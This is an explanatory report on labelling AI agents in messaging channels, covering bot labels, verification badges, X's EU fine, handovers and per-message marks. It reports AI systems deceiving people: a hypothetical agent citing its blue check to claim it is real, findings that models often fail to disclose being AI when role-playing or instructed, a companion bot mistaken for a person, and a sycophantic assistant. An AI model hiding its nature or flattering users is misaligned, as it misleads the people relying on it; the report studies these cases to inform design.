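Some newer evidence is consistent with this. In Zhou and colleagues' review, people were less generous towards artificial partners, and in Miederer and colleagues' meta-analysis, customers reacted less warmly to automated agents. The drop in comments on Twitter also suggests that people put less effort into communicating with an account they know is a bot.

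Other results weaken the case. Zhou and colleagues found little difference in trust, and the pupils in Henan were more willing to interact with a labelled bot. In Gamage and colleagues' experiment, labels on images made no significant difference to how likely people were to like, comment on or share them. However, people were unlikely to do any of these things even without a label, so there was little room for labels to reduce engagement. Their average likelihood of liking an image was about 1.7 on a five-point scale.

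Disclosure therefore seems to reduce cooperation most when an agent needs effort or generosity from people, and less when it needs only a click. None of these newer experiments repeated Luo's test with real purchases, so how much disclosure reduces a current agent's sales remains uncertain. A company that cites the 2019 figure to justify a faint label is relying on how customers felt about a much older kind of chatbot.

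### The case for softer labels

On one view, designers help people by making a "bot" label less prominent if it mainly triggers prejudice. If an agent answers billing questions as accurately as the company's staff, a customer who sees the label and waits forty minutes for a person is worse off for having read it. Similarly, one Twitter bot announced vaccine appointments in New York to 160,000 followers, and anyone who ignored it because they associated bots with spam might have missed an appointment.

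The weakness of this argument is that the benefit depends on the customer believing something false. Customers who think they are talking to a person may be patient with a slow answer, return a favour, or accept a recommendation because they assume someone will stand behind it. If they would have refused had they known they were dealing with a machine, the company cannot count the extra sales or cooperation as freely given. Hiding the label also leaves any prejudice against bots in place and adds a second mistaken belief, that the account belongs to a person.

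This reply does not apply to someone who knows about the agent and doesn't care, though a prominent label would do little harm in that case. It also doesn't require a label to look like a warning. A "softer" label may be gentler in tone or harder to see, and only the harder-to-see kind depends on people being mistaken. A calm label can still be effective, since the plain "Made with AI" did better than most of the other designs in Gamage and colleagues' experiment.

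A designer can therefore leave out the red triangle and keep the word "bot" large enough to notice. If customers then avoid an agent that would have served them well, the company can explain what the agent does, show how often it solves the problem, and offer a quick way to reach a person if it fails.

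## Deciding what a verification badge vouches for

An "AI bot" label shows what kind of account a message comes from, while a verification badge is a claim about who or what is behind the account. A check mark alone doesn't specify the claim, so readers decide for themselves what it means. A designer needs to decide what the badge confirms before putting one on an agent's account. Platforms have used badges, or could use them, for at least five claims.

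| Claim | What the platform has to check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The account belongs to the named organisation | Documents, or control of the organisation's website or email | Whether a person or software writes the messages |
| A real person holds the account | An identity document or similar proof | Whether that person writes the messages |
| The holder is notable | Press coverage or a large following | Whether the posts are true |
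| The holder pays | A working card | Who the holder is |
| Someone has reviewed the software | Its permissions, security and behaviour in tests | Whether a given answer is right |

### An accurate check that misleads

A check mark on an agent's account usually shows who owns the account. For example, a bank proves that an account is its own, and the platform adds a check mark. But if the account is called "Clara" and has a woman's portrait, a reader may well take the check mark to mean that Clara is a real person, as with the blue check mark beside Big sis Billie's picture. The same check mark beside "Northern Bank alerts" and a logo would more naturally seem to be about the bank. So the name and picture partly determine which claim people think the platform has confirmed.

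Platforms themselves have sometimes encouraged people to read a badge as a sign that a human runs the account. In an August 2023 risk assessment, quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), X wrote that the checkmarks it sold with subscriptions should indicate that an account is real, "i.e. that a real human operates an account". But X asked subscribers for little more than a payment and a confirmed phone number, and someone who has both can still connect the account to an agent.

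### What people thought a check required

Twitter introduced its blue check in 2009 to deal with impostors. At first it reserved the check for accounts it judged active, notable and authentic, and proving authenticity could involve sending a photo of a driving licence. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the same check for about $8 a month without asking for proof of identity. Somebody bought one for an account impersonating the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account. It paused sales within days, then resumed them in December with extra conditions, including a confirmed phone number.

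A few weeks later, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Account Verification on Social Media*, asked 299 American adults what an account needed to be verified. Respondents chose from nine requirements, once for social media in general and once for each of three platforms.

| Platform | Thought it confirmed identity | Thought it required payment | What it actually required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media in general | 87% | 8% | Varied |
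| Facebook | 75% | 9% | Identity, no payment |
| TikTok | 65% | 11% | Identity, no payment |
| Twitter (blue check) | 52% | 57% | Payment, no proof of identity |

Most respondents knew that Twitter's check now cost money, yet about half believed that Twitter still confirmed identity. The two groups add up to 324, which is 25 more than the number of respondents, so at least 25 people must have chosen both. Evidently, some people who know that a badge is for sale do not realize that the old vetting has ended.

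Some of the confusion was reasonable. Accounts that Twitter had vetted before the change still had an identical blue check, and respondents may have been thinking of those, although the question asked about current requirements. In the survey, 88% of respondents also failed an attention check. Xiao and colleagues kept their answers because the instruction was confusing and the written replies showed that people were paying attention.

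One of those written questions asked what a "verified" badge means in general. About 61% of respondents wrote that the account holder was who they claimed to be. This figure includes answers such as "not a bot", so it is unclear how many people thought the badge confirmed a name and how many thought it confirmed a human. About 7% thought it meant the account was credible or factually reliable.

In 2023, Powers, Gravel and colleagues asked 1,600 American adults to describe in their own words how either Twitter or Facebook verified accounts (*I can say I'm John Travolta . . . but I'm not John Travolta*, 2024). About 18% of each group described a check that account holders were real humans and not bots. The true share may be higher, because people who did not mention bots might still have agreed with the idea if asked. Reading the badge as proof of a human would be especially harmful on an agent's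 account, because the badge would persuade people of the opposite of what the automation label shows.

Only 25% of those asked about Twitter mentioned confirmed identity, down from 52% in the earlier survey. Powers and colleagues tentatively suggest that understanding had improved, but part of the fall probably comes from asking an open question instead of offering a list. When Xiao and colleagues asked about verification in general, 87% picked identity from the list but only 61% wrote it unprompted. If the same proportion applied to Twitter, an open question in the earlier survey would have produced about 36% rather than 52%, so the real improvement may have been nearer 11 percentage points than 27.

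By the second survey, Facebook was also selling its badge, though it still required a government ID. Only 10% of the people asked about Facebook mentioned payment, compared with 56% for Twitter, where the change had been in the news for months. A platform that uses a help page to redefine the badge on agents' accounts should expect most users to keep using the old definition.

### Badges and belief

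A badge that confirms ownership should not make a post's content more believable, except where the content depends on who is speaking. The first experiments, two 2019 studies summarised by Xiao and colleagues, suggested that it doesn't. Vaidya and colleagues found that people did not treat Twitter's check as a sign of credibility, and Edgerly and Vraga found that it made no significant difference to how credible people found a news-related tweet. Morris and colleagues had earlier suggested that the check did add credibility, but they had asked people which features they considered, and people can overrate a feature's influence on them.

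Powers and colleagues tested the badge in a setting where it was more likely to affect people's judgment. Each participant saw two contradictory posts from accounts with similar authority. In one pair, "Sherling Police Dept." and "Sherling Police Department" disagreed about whether there was a bomb threat downtown. In the other, two doctors disagreed about a risk from coffee. One account in each pair, chosen at random, had a badge. Participants favoured the post with the badge 44% of the time and the other post 24% of the time, while 32% thought either could be right. The badge therefore influenced people when they had little other information, which fits with the earlier null results for single posts. It had the same effect in Twitter's design as in Facebook's, even though only Facebook still checked identity.

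The researchers then showed each participant one of eight invented verification policies and asked about the same two posts again. The policies differed in whether anyone or only notable accounts could apply, whether applicants had to show a government ID or only confirm a phone number or email, and whether the badge was free.

| Policy | Found the badged post more credible |
|---|---|
| Notable accounts only | 81% |
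| Open to anyone | 69% |
| Government ID | 78% |
| Phone or email | 72% |
| Free | 77% |
| Paid | 73% |

The first two choices made a statistically significant difference, and payment did not. Fewer people found a paid policy acceptable (43%) than a free one (64%), but they seem to have objected to the price without concluding that paid accounts were less believable. Payment could still have had as large an effect as the ID requirement, which made a difference of six points. With about 800 people in each group, the 95% interval for payment's 3.6-point difference runs from roughly −0.6 to 7.8.

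All of these shares are far above the original 44%. By then the survey had drawn participants' attention to the badge by asking them to define verification and read a policy about it. Powers and colleagues warn that a fraudster could also draw attention to a badge by pointing to it in a message. An agent that answers "Are you real?" with "Yes, look at my blue check" would exploit the badge's ambiguity in the same way, and an operator can forbid such answers in the agent's instructions.

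### Who bought the check

Xiao and colleagues also measured what Twitter's check meant in practice. They took 15 million English-language tweets from October 2022, recorded the verification status of the accounts behind them just before the change, and checked again in January 2023, which left 2.85 million accounts. Their counts imply that just over half of the blue checks in the sample, about 23,300 of 43,500, now belonged to accounts that had paid without going through the older vetting. After two months, a blue check was therefore weak evidence that Twitter had vetted an account's identity, at least among people who tweeted often enough to fall into the sample.

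The researchers then read the tweets of a few hundred accounts. Journalists held 36% of the older checks but under 1% of the paid ones. Promoters of one cryptocurrency were more common among paying accounts than among accounts with older checks or ordinary users. Xiao and colleagues suspect that these promoters paid to look legitimate. They may also have wanted more reach, because Twitter had promised subscribers priority in replies and search.

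### The European decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. About €45 million of the fine was for the blue check, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026). The rest was for X's advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data.

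The Act forbids interfaces that deceive users or materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission's main objection was that X had kept a design that people had learned to trust over 13 years while replacing the vetting behind it. Clicking the checkmark still opened a box with the words "This account is verified". Accounts that had passed an optional identity check got the same badge as accounts that had not, and only the letters "ID" in that box distinguished them. The decision includes a "verified" Donald Duck as an example.

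X had staff review applications, but the Commission calculated that they could have spent only 53 to 79 seconds on each. Users had to click three times from the timeline to reach the explanation of what the checkmark meant. Staff had warned before the launch that the new checkmark could confuse people, and X told the Commission that it had never tested how users understood it. The Commission compared X unfavourably with Meta, which also sells a badge but asks for a photo ID, so charging money was not the main problem.

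X replied, among other things, that people generally knew the badge's new meaning, that the survey evidence was weak and that Twitter's older system had also been flawed. The Commission rejected these arguments. Powers and colleagues' results lend some support to the first, although a quarter of the people in their study still said, unprompted, that Twitter confirmed identity.

The Commission relied on Xiao and colleagues' study, but the study supports some of the decision's claims less strongly than the decision implies. The decision quotes a line suggesting that older people and those with weaker digital skills may be more likely to misunderstand the check, but the correlations were about 0.03 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Powers and colleagues' experiment, older people were less swayed by a badge, with 24% of those over 70 favouring the badged post, compared with 52%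 of those under 30. The decision also presents the cryptocurrency finding as an analysis of 2.85 million accounts, but it came from the hand-read samples, which included 157 paying accounts. Neither point undermines the main finding that many people misread the check.

X had 60 working days to explain how it would end the deception, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). It appealed in February 2026 and proposed changes to the check in March. By July it had renamed "verified" users "premium" users, according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). X's help page says that this change applies only in the European Economic Area and that otherwise "It's business as usual".

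The Commission accepted a compliance plan from X that month, but *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) covers only advertising and researchers' access and does not mention the check. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's appeal. In *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Cook and Chan (2026) quote a Commission spokesperson saying the Commission is ready to defend the decision in court.

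Renaming the badge corrects a false label, but most people see the check in the timeline, where it appears without the label. *Renting credibility*, a 2026 post by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the badge still gives scammers false credibility. It is not yet known whether Europeans now read the check differently. For the designer of a new channel, it is simpler to avoid any symbol whose usual meaning the platform can't guarantee.

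### When the check is missing

Badges work against impostors only if people notice that an impostor has none. Research on web browsers suggests that people rarely do. For years, browsers displayed a company's legal name beside the web address if the company had passed a stricter identity check called Extended Validation. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a large field experiment in which Chrome hid the name from some users. Most measures of their behaviour did not change. In follow-up surveys, the team tried 14 variations on how browsers display a site's identity and address, and none significantly changed people's understanding of who ran a login page or how secure it was.

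These users were on genuine sites, so carrying on did them no harm. But a fake site without the name would have looked just as normal to them. Nothing on the screen shows that a mark is missing, so a person can notice only by remembering that this particular site usually has one, and most sites never had one.

The same is true of an inbox, where friends and colleagues have no badges. If a clinic's agent has a badge and a fraudster copies its name and picture, the copy looks like every other chat in the list. The platform needs a second defence that works even if nobody notices the missing badge. It could refuse new accounts whose names closely match a confirmed organisation's, or put a visible warning on an unconfirmed account that claims to belong to one. A warning gives people something to see, although they can miss it, as the state-media tags showed.

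### What existing schemes check

Several current or recent verification schemes that could apply to an agent confirm quite different things. In 2023, Gmail began showing a blue check for companies that prove they own their email domain and the logo beside their name. The check confirms which organisation sent the email, but not whether a person wrote it. In 2020, Discord began verifying the identity of developers of widely used bots. It places a check inside the label that marks the account as a bot, so the check is hard to mistake for proof of a human, though a user may still take it as a promise that the bot is safe.

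Powers and colleagues found that LinkedIn has let members in the United States confirm their identity through an outside ID service and has verified some people through a company email address. A company address would be poor evidence that an account holder is human, because an agent with a service account often has one too. X uses gold checks for businesses and grey ones for governments. Buzz, the work chat service, gives each agent its own cryptographic key, so it can confirm that two messages came from the same agent. The key alone does not identify the organisation that runs the agent.

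All of these checks establish something about an account at one moment. Xiao and colleagues point out that verification offers no protection if somebody later breaks into a verified account. An agent's developers can also replace its underlying model overnight. When a subscriber changes their name, handle or photo, X suspends the blue check until staff review the account again. A badge for reviewed software would need a similar rule for changes to the model or its permissions, and might then be suspended much of the time.

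### Badge options for an agent

Leaving out the badge is the simplest choice, and in a workplace channel it is usually the right one. An administrator decides who can join, so there is little for a badge to confirm, and people could misread it. If a public platform leaves it out, customers have no easy way to tell a bank's own agent from an imitation.

A badge of a different shape or colour avoids the associations of the blue check, but people have to learn what it means, which can take time. In Xiao and colleagues' survey about Twitter's checks, 80% of respondents did not know what gold meant and 87% did not know what grey meant. Only 9% gave the right answer for gold and 5% for grey. The colours were only weeks old at the time, so understanding may have improved since.

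A written label seems to have helped Twitter users more than the colour of a badge did. When Xiao and colleagues ran a pilot survey in December 2022, Twitter's grey check came with the word "Official", and respondents trusted it more than the blue check. By a second pilot in January, Twitter had removed the word, and every respondent wrote that they did not know what a grey check meant. The pilots had only 15 and 25 respondents and asked somewhat different questions.

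People can understand a line naming the responsible organisation, such as "Run by Hillside Clinic", without having to learn what it means. It states in words who runs the agent, and it is much harder to misread as "this is a real person" than a symbol is. It also takes up more room, so notifications may have to omit it and rely on the "(bot)" in the agent's name to identify it as an agent. Organisations' names can be confusingly alike, as with the two Sherling police accounts, so the line should link to the organisation's own website, which should also list the agent's account. Xiao and colleagues mention links from authoritative websites as one way to confirm identity without collecting documents. This also spares an employee from handing over a passport on the agent's behalf.

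For most public channels, the best combination is probably an automation label and a line naming the confirmed organisation, with no check mark. No experiment has compared these designs on agents' accounts, so this recommendation rests on what people misunderstood about older badges. If the platform also sells subscriptions, it should mark subscribers with a different symbol, as the messaging app Signal does for its donors. If it reviews agents' software, it can describe the review on the profile, where there is room to explain which permissions the review covered.

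### One badge and three readers

Hillside Clinic uses an agent on a public messaging platform to manage appointments. The account is called "Sofia", shows a portrait of a woman in a white coat, and has a blue check because the clinic proved that it owns the account. Sofia tells three patients that their appointments have moved to Thursday and that they can reply with questions about their tablets.

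Ruth remembers when a check mark meant that a platform had seen someone's ID, so she concludes that Sofia is a nurse whose identity the platform has confirmed. She writes back that she has been feeling faint since Sunday and waits for Sofia to ring her, but nobody at the clinic is reading the chat.

Dev knows people can buy check marks for a few dollars a month, so he takes the message for a scam, ignores it, and turns up on the original day. His scepticism would have made sense on X, but this platform had confirmed the sender.

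A platform gives a medical agent a verification badge without ever looking at its answers. Tomas assumes that the platform would not have done this unless the agent's advice was sound. He asks the agent whether he can double a missed dose and follows the answer without calling the pharmacy.

The clinic changes the name to "Hillside bot" and the portrait to a calendar icon. The platform replaces the check mark with "AI bot, run by Hillside Clinic" and links the clinic's name to its website. The account no longer looks like a nurse to Ruth, but she may still assume that staff read the replies. The agent's messages therefore need to include the number to ring when someone feels ill. Dev can follow the link and see that the clinic's site lists the account.

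Tomas is harder to help. He trusts the clinic, with good reason, and he can see from the new line that the agent belongs to it, which is correct. No badge or label will stop him from asking about his dose. The clinic has to decide whether its agent should answer such questions, and it chooses to send them to a pharmacist.

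## Marking messages in long chats, handovers and shared accounts

The label "AI bot, run by Hillside Clinic" is accurate only while the agent writes everything the account sends. If a nurse steps in to answer Ruth, the label is wrong about the nurse's messages, and if the agent then resumes, Ruth cannot see where the nurse stopped. Long conversations are a separate problem because someone who has chatted with the clinic for a year may not have read the label since the first day. Marks on individual messages can help with both problems, but they take up space and can lower readers' opinion of a person who lets an agent write.

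### When the reader sees the cue

A platform can disclose that an account is an AI agent once, in an opening notice, or keep a label in a header that stays on screen as messages scroll. It can also mark every message or repeat the notice from time to time.

| Cue | Visible late in a long chat | Shows a change of author | Stays with a forwarded message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | No | No | No |
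| Fixed header | Yes | Only the current author | No |
| Message mark | Yes | Yes | If the platform copies it |
| Periodic reminder | Now and then | No | No |

An opening notice is the easiest cue to add and suits a five-minute chat about a parcel. In a longer chat it scrolls away, as it did for Wongbandue. A fixed header stays visible and works well if one author writes throughout. In a thread with several authors, though, a reader who scrolls back sees the current author's label above messages that someone else wrote, so only a mark on each message shows who wrote what.

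An agent can also disclose what it is when somebody asks. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen and Wallbridge, 2026) recommends building this behaviour into models. In its tests, models often disclosed that they were AI under ordinary conditions, but did so much less when playing a role, and hardly ever under some instructions designed to suppress disclosure. An honest answer might have helped Wongbandue, who kept asking, but Billie was the kind of role in which models disclose less. Answering on request is a useful backup, but it doesn't help people who never think to ask.

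Readers can miss a notice even when it is right next to the text. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults a short text about nutrition. For about half of them, a line directly beneath the text stated that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. Participants rated the text, retold it in a WhatsApp message to a friend, and then answered whether the text had named its author. Only 41.5% of those who were shown the line noticed it. Of those who were not, 7% thought the text had named a source.

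*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives a much more favorable figure. Of the 494 people who saw an AI label before a chat, 97.8% remembered it when asked at the end of the survey. However, 98% of people who saw no label also knew that they had talked to a chatbot, so some of the 494 may have inferred that there had been a label. A mark on a message is more like König's line than like a label shown before a chat, because both are a few words beside a text that people are busy reading.

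Repeating a mark gives readers more chances to notice it. If readers had an independent 40% chance of noticing each mark, 92% of them would notice at least one of five (1 − 0.6⁵). The real figure is probably lower, because someone who overlooks the first mark is likely to overlook the next four.

### Remembering who wrote what

Source memory, or memory for who said something, is usually weaker than item memory, or memory for what was said. According to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, poor attention impairs source memory more than it impairs recognition of the item, and people confuse sources more often when the sources resemble each other. Messaging channels create both conditions, because people skim them between other tasks and everyone's words appear in the same typeface and column.

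According to the leading theory, the Source Monitoring Framework, people work out the source of a message from what else they remember, such as how it looked or what they felt on reading it, rather than looking up a stored tag. When those details aren't enough, they guess. Participants in *Source memory for advertisements* remembered rather poorly which statements had carried an advertising label, and they tended to attribute the less believable ones to advertising. Someone reading a thread that mixes people and agents might similarly attribute an agent's sensible advice to a colleague, or the colleague's odd remark to the agent.

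*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) measured source memory about a week after people had worked with a chatbot. The 184 participants thought of five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They had the chatbot's help with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste in its text; otherwise, they had to type their own. Few expected the later memory test, in which they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones and had to decide whether each idea and each sentence was their own work or had come with AI support.

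Participants recognised 87% of their sentences as ones they had worked on. The researchers estimated that participants' memory for the source depended on how the work had been divided.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Own | 38% | 79% |
| Own | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

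When participants had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they identified its source less accurately than chance, usually claiming the idea as theirs. They were about as confident in their wrong answers about these ideas as in their right ones.

Even the better scores include a lot of guessing. Zindulka and colleagues estimated that participants truly remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised. Someone who guesses the rest will be right about half the time, so the expected score is 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.5, or about 70%. The estimate for sentences was higher, at 62%, but participants had the sentences in front of them, and 58% of participants mentioned using writing style as a clue.

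These people were remembering their own work, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on people who only read an agent's messages. Readers might do worse because they have no memory of pasting or typing to rely on. They might also do better because they only have to tell two correspondents apart and aren't tempted to claim an idea for themselves. The result applies more directly to a support worker who edits an agent's drafts all week and then has to explain what they promised a customer. A mark that stays on the message would help both the worker and the customer.

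Content can still affect people who correctly remember its source. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), AI-edited images and videos led people to form false memories even though all of them were labelled. The paper suggests more prominent labels, prompts to reflect and reminders during use, but it didn't test any of these.

### Whether reminders help

Some American states now require companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, to remind users periodically that they are not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, criticised this approach in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Several studies have found that people attached to a chatbot already know what it is, so a reminder gives them no new information. It could even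 deepen the attachment, because people often confide in a chatbot when they think a machine won't judge them, and confiding in a companion tends to make people feel closer to it.

Reminding users that a chatbot is artificial may also distress them. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo describes users who find comfort in a chatbot and are sad that it is artificial. For an isolated person, a reminder at the wrong moment might deepen the loneliness that led them to the chatbot and, in the most extreme case, contribute to suicidal thoughts.

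The first part of this argument is the best supported. People can clearly become attached to a chatbot while knowing it is one, as Borges's experience with Liv also suggests. But this doesn't show that reminders cause attachment or distress, and no trial of periodic reminders appears to have tested either effect. The argument also concerns people who knowingly chose a chatbot. Someone who has mistaken an agent for a woman in New York, or has forgotten which of two support contacts is the agent, learns something from a reminder.

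One large experiment gives limited evidence on whether AI labels help or harm. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people interacted with an AI system that tended to flatter them. A basic AI disclosure changed none of the measured perceptions of the system, including how understood and cared for people felt. A warning about the flattery made the system seem less objective but did little to make people resist its advice. A plain notice therefore seems to do little harm or good when people already know they are talking to an AI. However, the experiment tested a single label rather than a repeated one, and the sample was not made up of isolated people who depended on a chatbot.

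In a shared channel, a designer could tie reminders that an agent is an AI to events instead of a timer. A reminder is more likely to be useful when a new member joins, when a conversation resumes after a month, or when an agent is about to spend money. A timer might interrupt someone describing a bereavement. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo likewise want research on when systems should pause reminders, and expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations. Nobody has compared the two kinds of timing, so using events is a reasonable guess that still needs testing.

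### Handovers between agents and people

A handover is the point in a conversation where a person takes over from an agent, or the reverse. In customer service, the person and the agent often reply under the same name, and customers may not realise that a person has joined. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, studied a telecommunications company whose website chat introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". In 61% of the chats they recorded, an employee answered in Lisa's place at least once.

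The researchers tested their notices on 120 people, who watched a video of a customer asking a fictitious company's equivalent of Lisa about a phone bill. The viewers then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed a person had taken part.

| Notice of human involvement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1.46 |
| At the start: a colleague may answer if the chatbot can't | 3.76 |
| At the handover: a colleague will answer this question | 6.17 |
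| Both | 6.06 |

With the opening notice alone, viewers' answers were spread widely across the scale, which is understandable because the notice said only that a person might join. The handover notice left little doubt, and adding the opening notice to it made no difference.

Gnewuch and colleagues then tried the notices on 8,966 of the company's customers in February 2019. Customers who knew about the staff wrote in longer and more natural sentences, and a follow-up experiment suggested that they wanted to make a good impression. The 2019 chatbot handled such sentences poorly and passed more of them to employees, which increased their workload. Current agents can read full sentences, so this extra work has probably shrunk. There is still reason to tell customers about the staff, because people who think that only software is reading may ask questions or share details that they would keep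 from an employee.

Marks on individual messages also let a reader find a handover afterwards. Intercom's customer service agent, Fin, used to have them. Shape of AI, a guide to interface design, describes the older version, in which each of Fin's messages carried an AI badge that stayed in place after a person took over. A customer could scroll back to the last badge to see where the person had started.

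Intercom has since removed the automatic mark. Intercom's *AI Agent Disclosure* says businesses that use Fin can now decide how to present it to their customers. They can still show an "AI Agent" label after the agent's name, but it is off by default for those that adopted Fin after a cut-off in July 2025 (10 July according to this page, 30 July according to a Fin help page). Intercom gives two reasons, both about the businesses that pay for Fin rather than the people who write to it: the change is in line with letting businesses choose Fin's name and logo, and it lets them fit disclosure to their own communication strategies.

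Intercom recommends that businesses use the label or an opening message that introduces Fin as an AI agent, or both. Its terms make the businesses responsible for informing people. In Intercom's own chat window, the opening message is already written, though a business can edit it. On WhatsApp, SMS or Slack, the business has to build the message into its own set-up. Email has a third option, a footer on every reply saying that the AI agent wrote it. This footer is on by default. A business could therefore mark every email from Fin but none of its chat messages.

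According to Fin's help page, the suggested opening message raised customers' satisfaction scores and did not significantly change how many conversations the agent resolved. The page gives no figures, and the test did not cover the label on each message. Even so, the result suggests that a business does not have to hide its agent to keep customers happy.

An opening message is a poor substitute for the old badge once a person joins the chat. Suppose a business renames Fin "Sophie" and turns off the label, and an employee called Dan joins the conversation. A customer who rereads the thread a week later sees two first names and has to remember which one was software.

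*The Human-or-Machine Matter* (2023) raises the question of whether people's messages should be marked too, and identifies operations run partly by people and partly by machines as a likely case for making the difference clear. Leaving Dan's messages unmarked may have risks. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research showing that when only some items carry a warning, people find the rest more credible, even after the labelling policy is explained. In a thread where most of an agent's messages are marked, one that a software fault leaves unmarked will look like Dan's. If Dan's messages carry their own mark, such as "Dan, support team", readers don't have to infer from a missing mark that he wrote them.

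### Messages under a person's name

When an agent writes a message for an account holder, readers seem to give the account holder full credit for the words. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine an email of about 230 words from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you from a close friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter or feedback on a marketing project, and ChatGPT had written all four. One group read that Alex had written every word, another that Alex had generated the whole message with AI and changed nothing, and a third that it could be either. A fourth group read nothing about how the email was written. Everyone then rated Alex on ten qualities, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

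On a standardised scale, Alex scored 0.39 when participants were told Alex had written the email and −0.94 when they were told Alex had used AI, a gap of 1.69 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. One participant in the AI group called Alex "lazy and insincere". Participants who were told nothing about how the email was written gave Alex 0.43, statistically the same as those told Alex had written it. They had little reason for this trust, since 46% of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

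The group that read it could be either gave Alex 0.13. If people average the two possible impressions according to how likely they think each one is, this score shows how likely they thought it was that AI had written the message:

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) = 0.20

So even after a direct hint, they behaved as if there was only about a one in five chance.

The preprint reports the first experiment, which had 647 participants. Molnar describes the same pattern among more than 1,300 people in *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was written by AI*, an article reprinted by AM 920 The Answer. According to the University of Michigan's copy of the article, *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, the final paper appeared in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. Molnar adds in that copy that participants' own use of AI made little difference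 to how they judged senders.

The penalty is probably smaller when the AI helps less. Zhu and Molnar tested the extreme case, in which Alex contributed none of the wording. They cite earlier work by Glikson and Asscher, where an AI-assisted apology seemed less sincere, but the effect was smaller if the AI had only translated it or corrected the grammar. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* reports a similar pattern at work, where heavy AI assistance reduced trust in supervisors in particular.

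*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (Diamond, 2024) found no significant penalty. Twenty-six volunteers, mostly science and engineering students, rated 18 text messages, some with a note that AI had helped to write them. The note lowered ratings by at most a third of a point out of ten, but with so few people, the study could have missed a drop of half a point or more. It also asked about each message's tone and clarity but not about the sender's character, so readers could have found a message clear and still thought its sender lazy.

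### Whether delegation needs a notice

*Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence*, a blog post by someone who runs two agents for their own mail, describes senior executives whose staff answered letters for them. Staff typed some replies from dictation and wrote others from a short instruction. The executives never saw some of the letters. None of the replies carried a notice, because everyone in those offices regarded this as ordinary delegation, with the staff accountable for what they sent.

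On this view, the sender owes the recipient a reply that the sender will stand behind, whether a secretary or an agent typed it. Compulsory marks would also be hardest on people who need help with writing. Diamond points out that anxiety and depression can make even a text message hard to write, and someone in that position may not want to announce it with every message.

The blogger nevertheless marks messages that an agent writes or sends. Experienced staff almost never invented a fact, but agents sometimes do, and one invented detail would make people trust the rest of the blogger's mail less. Zhu and Molnar give another reason: a thank-you letter shows that someone cares partly because it took time to write, so if an agent wrote it in seconds, the reader is giving credit for effort that nobody made.

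The comparison with staff also assumes that recipients know replies are often delegated. People who write to a chief executive can guess that an assistant may reply, and they read the answer with that in mind. Zhu and Molnar's participants did not do this for Alex. Until readers routinely expect friends and colleagues to delegate their messages, an unmarked message will leave them with a false belief about who wrote it. A notice therefore seems necessary when the sender has not read the message, or when its value lies in the sender's effort. A spelling correction needs no notice, and a confirmation that a meeting has moved to Tuesday needs only a small mark.

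The wording of a mark should show what the agent did. The blogger's Slack connector adds a visible "sent using" tag to messages that an agent sends. The tag identifies the software that delivered the words but not who chose them, so it would look the same on a message the blogger had dictated and one the agent had composed alone. The blogger therefore adds a signature. At the time of the post, one version meant "my words, sent by my agent", and another meant that the agent had written the words under the blogger's direction. Messages that the blogger wrote or thoroughly edited, and sent by hand, had neither signature. When in doubt, the blogger uses the signature that claims less.

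This scheme gives recipients information they are likely to want, but it depends on the sender's honesty and judgement. The blogger expects recipients to learn the signatures after two or three messages, but nobody has tested this. Each sender could also invent a different set of signatures. A platform can apply a uniform "sent by an agent" mark to anything that arrives through a software connection, but not to text that somebody pastes from a chatbot, because that looks the same to the platform as typed text.

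### One thread, marked in two ways

Leila's new bed has arrived with a cracked slat, and she contacts the furniture shop, Oakway, by chat. Oakway sends the odd-numbered messages in the twelve-message thread, some written by its AI agent and some by Martin, who works in support.

| Message | Content | Author | First marking | Second marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greeting that introduces the AI agent | Agent | Oakway Support | Oakway bot (AI) |
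| 3 | Request for the order number | Agent | Oakway Support | Oakway bot (AI) |
| 5 | Five-day wait for a new slat | Agent | Oakway Support | Oakway bot (AI) |
| 7 | Apology and offer to ring the depot | Martin | Oakway Support | Martin, support team |
| 9 | Delivery on Thursday morning | Agent's draft, which Martin checked and sent | Oakway Support | Martin, from an AI draft |
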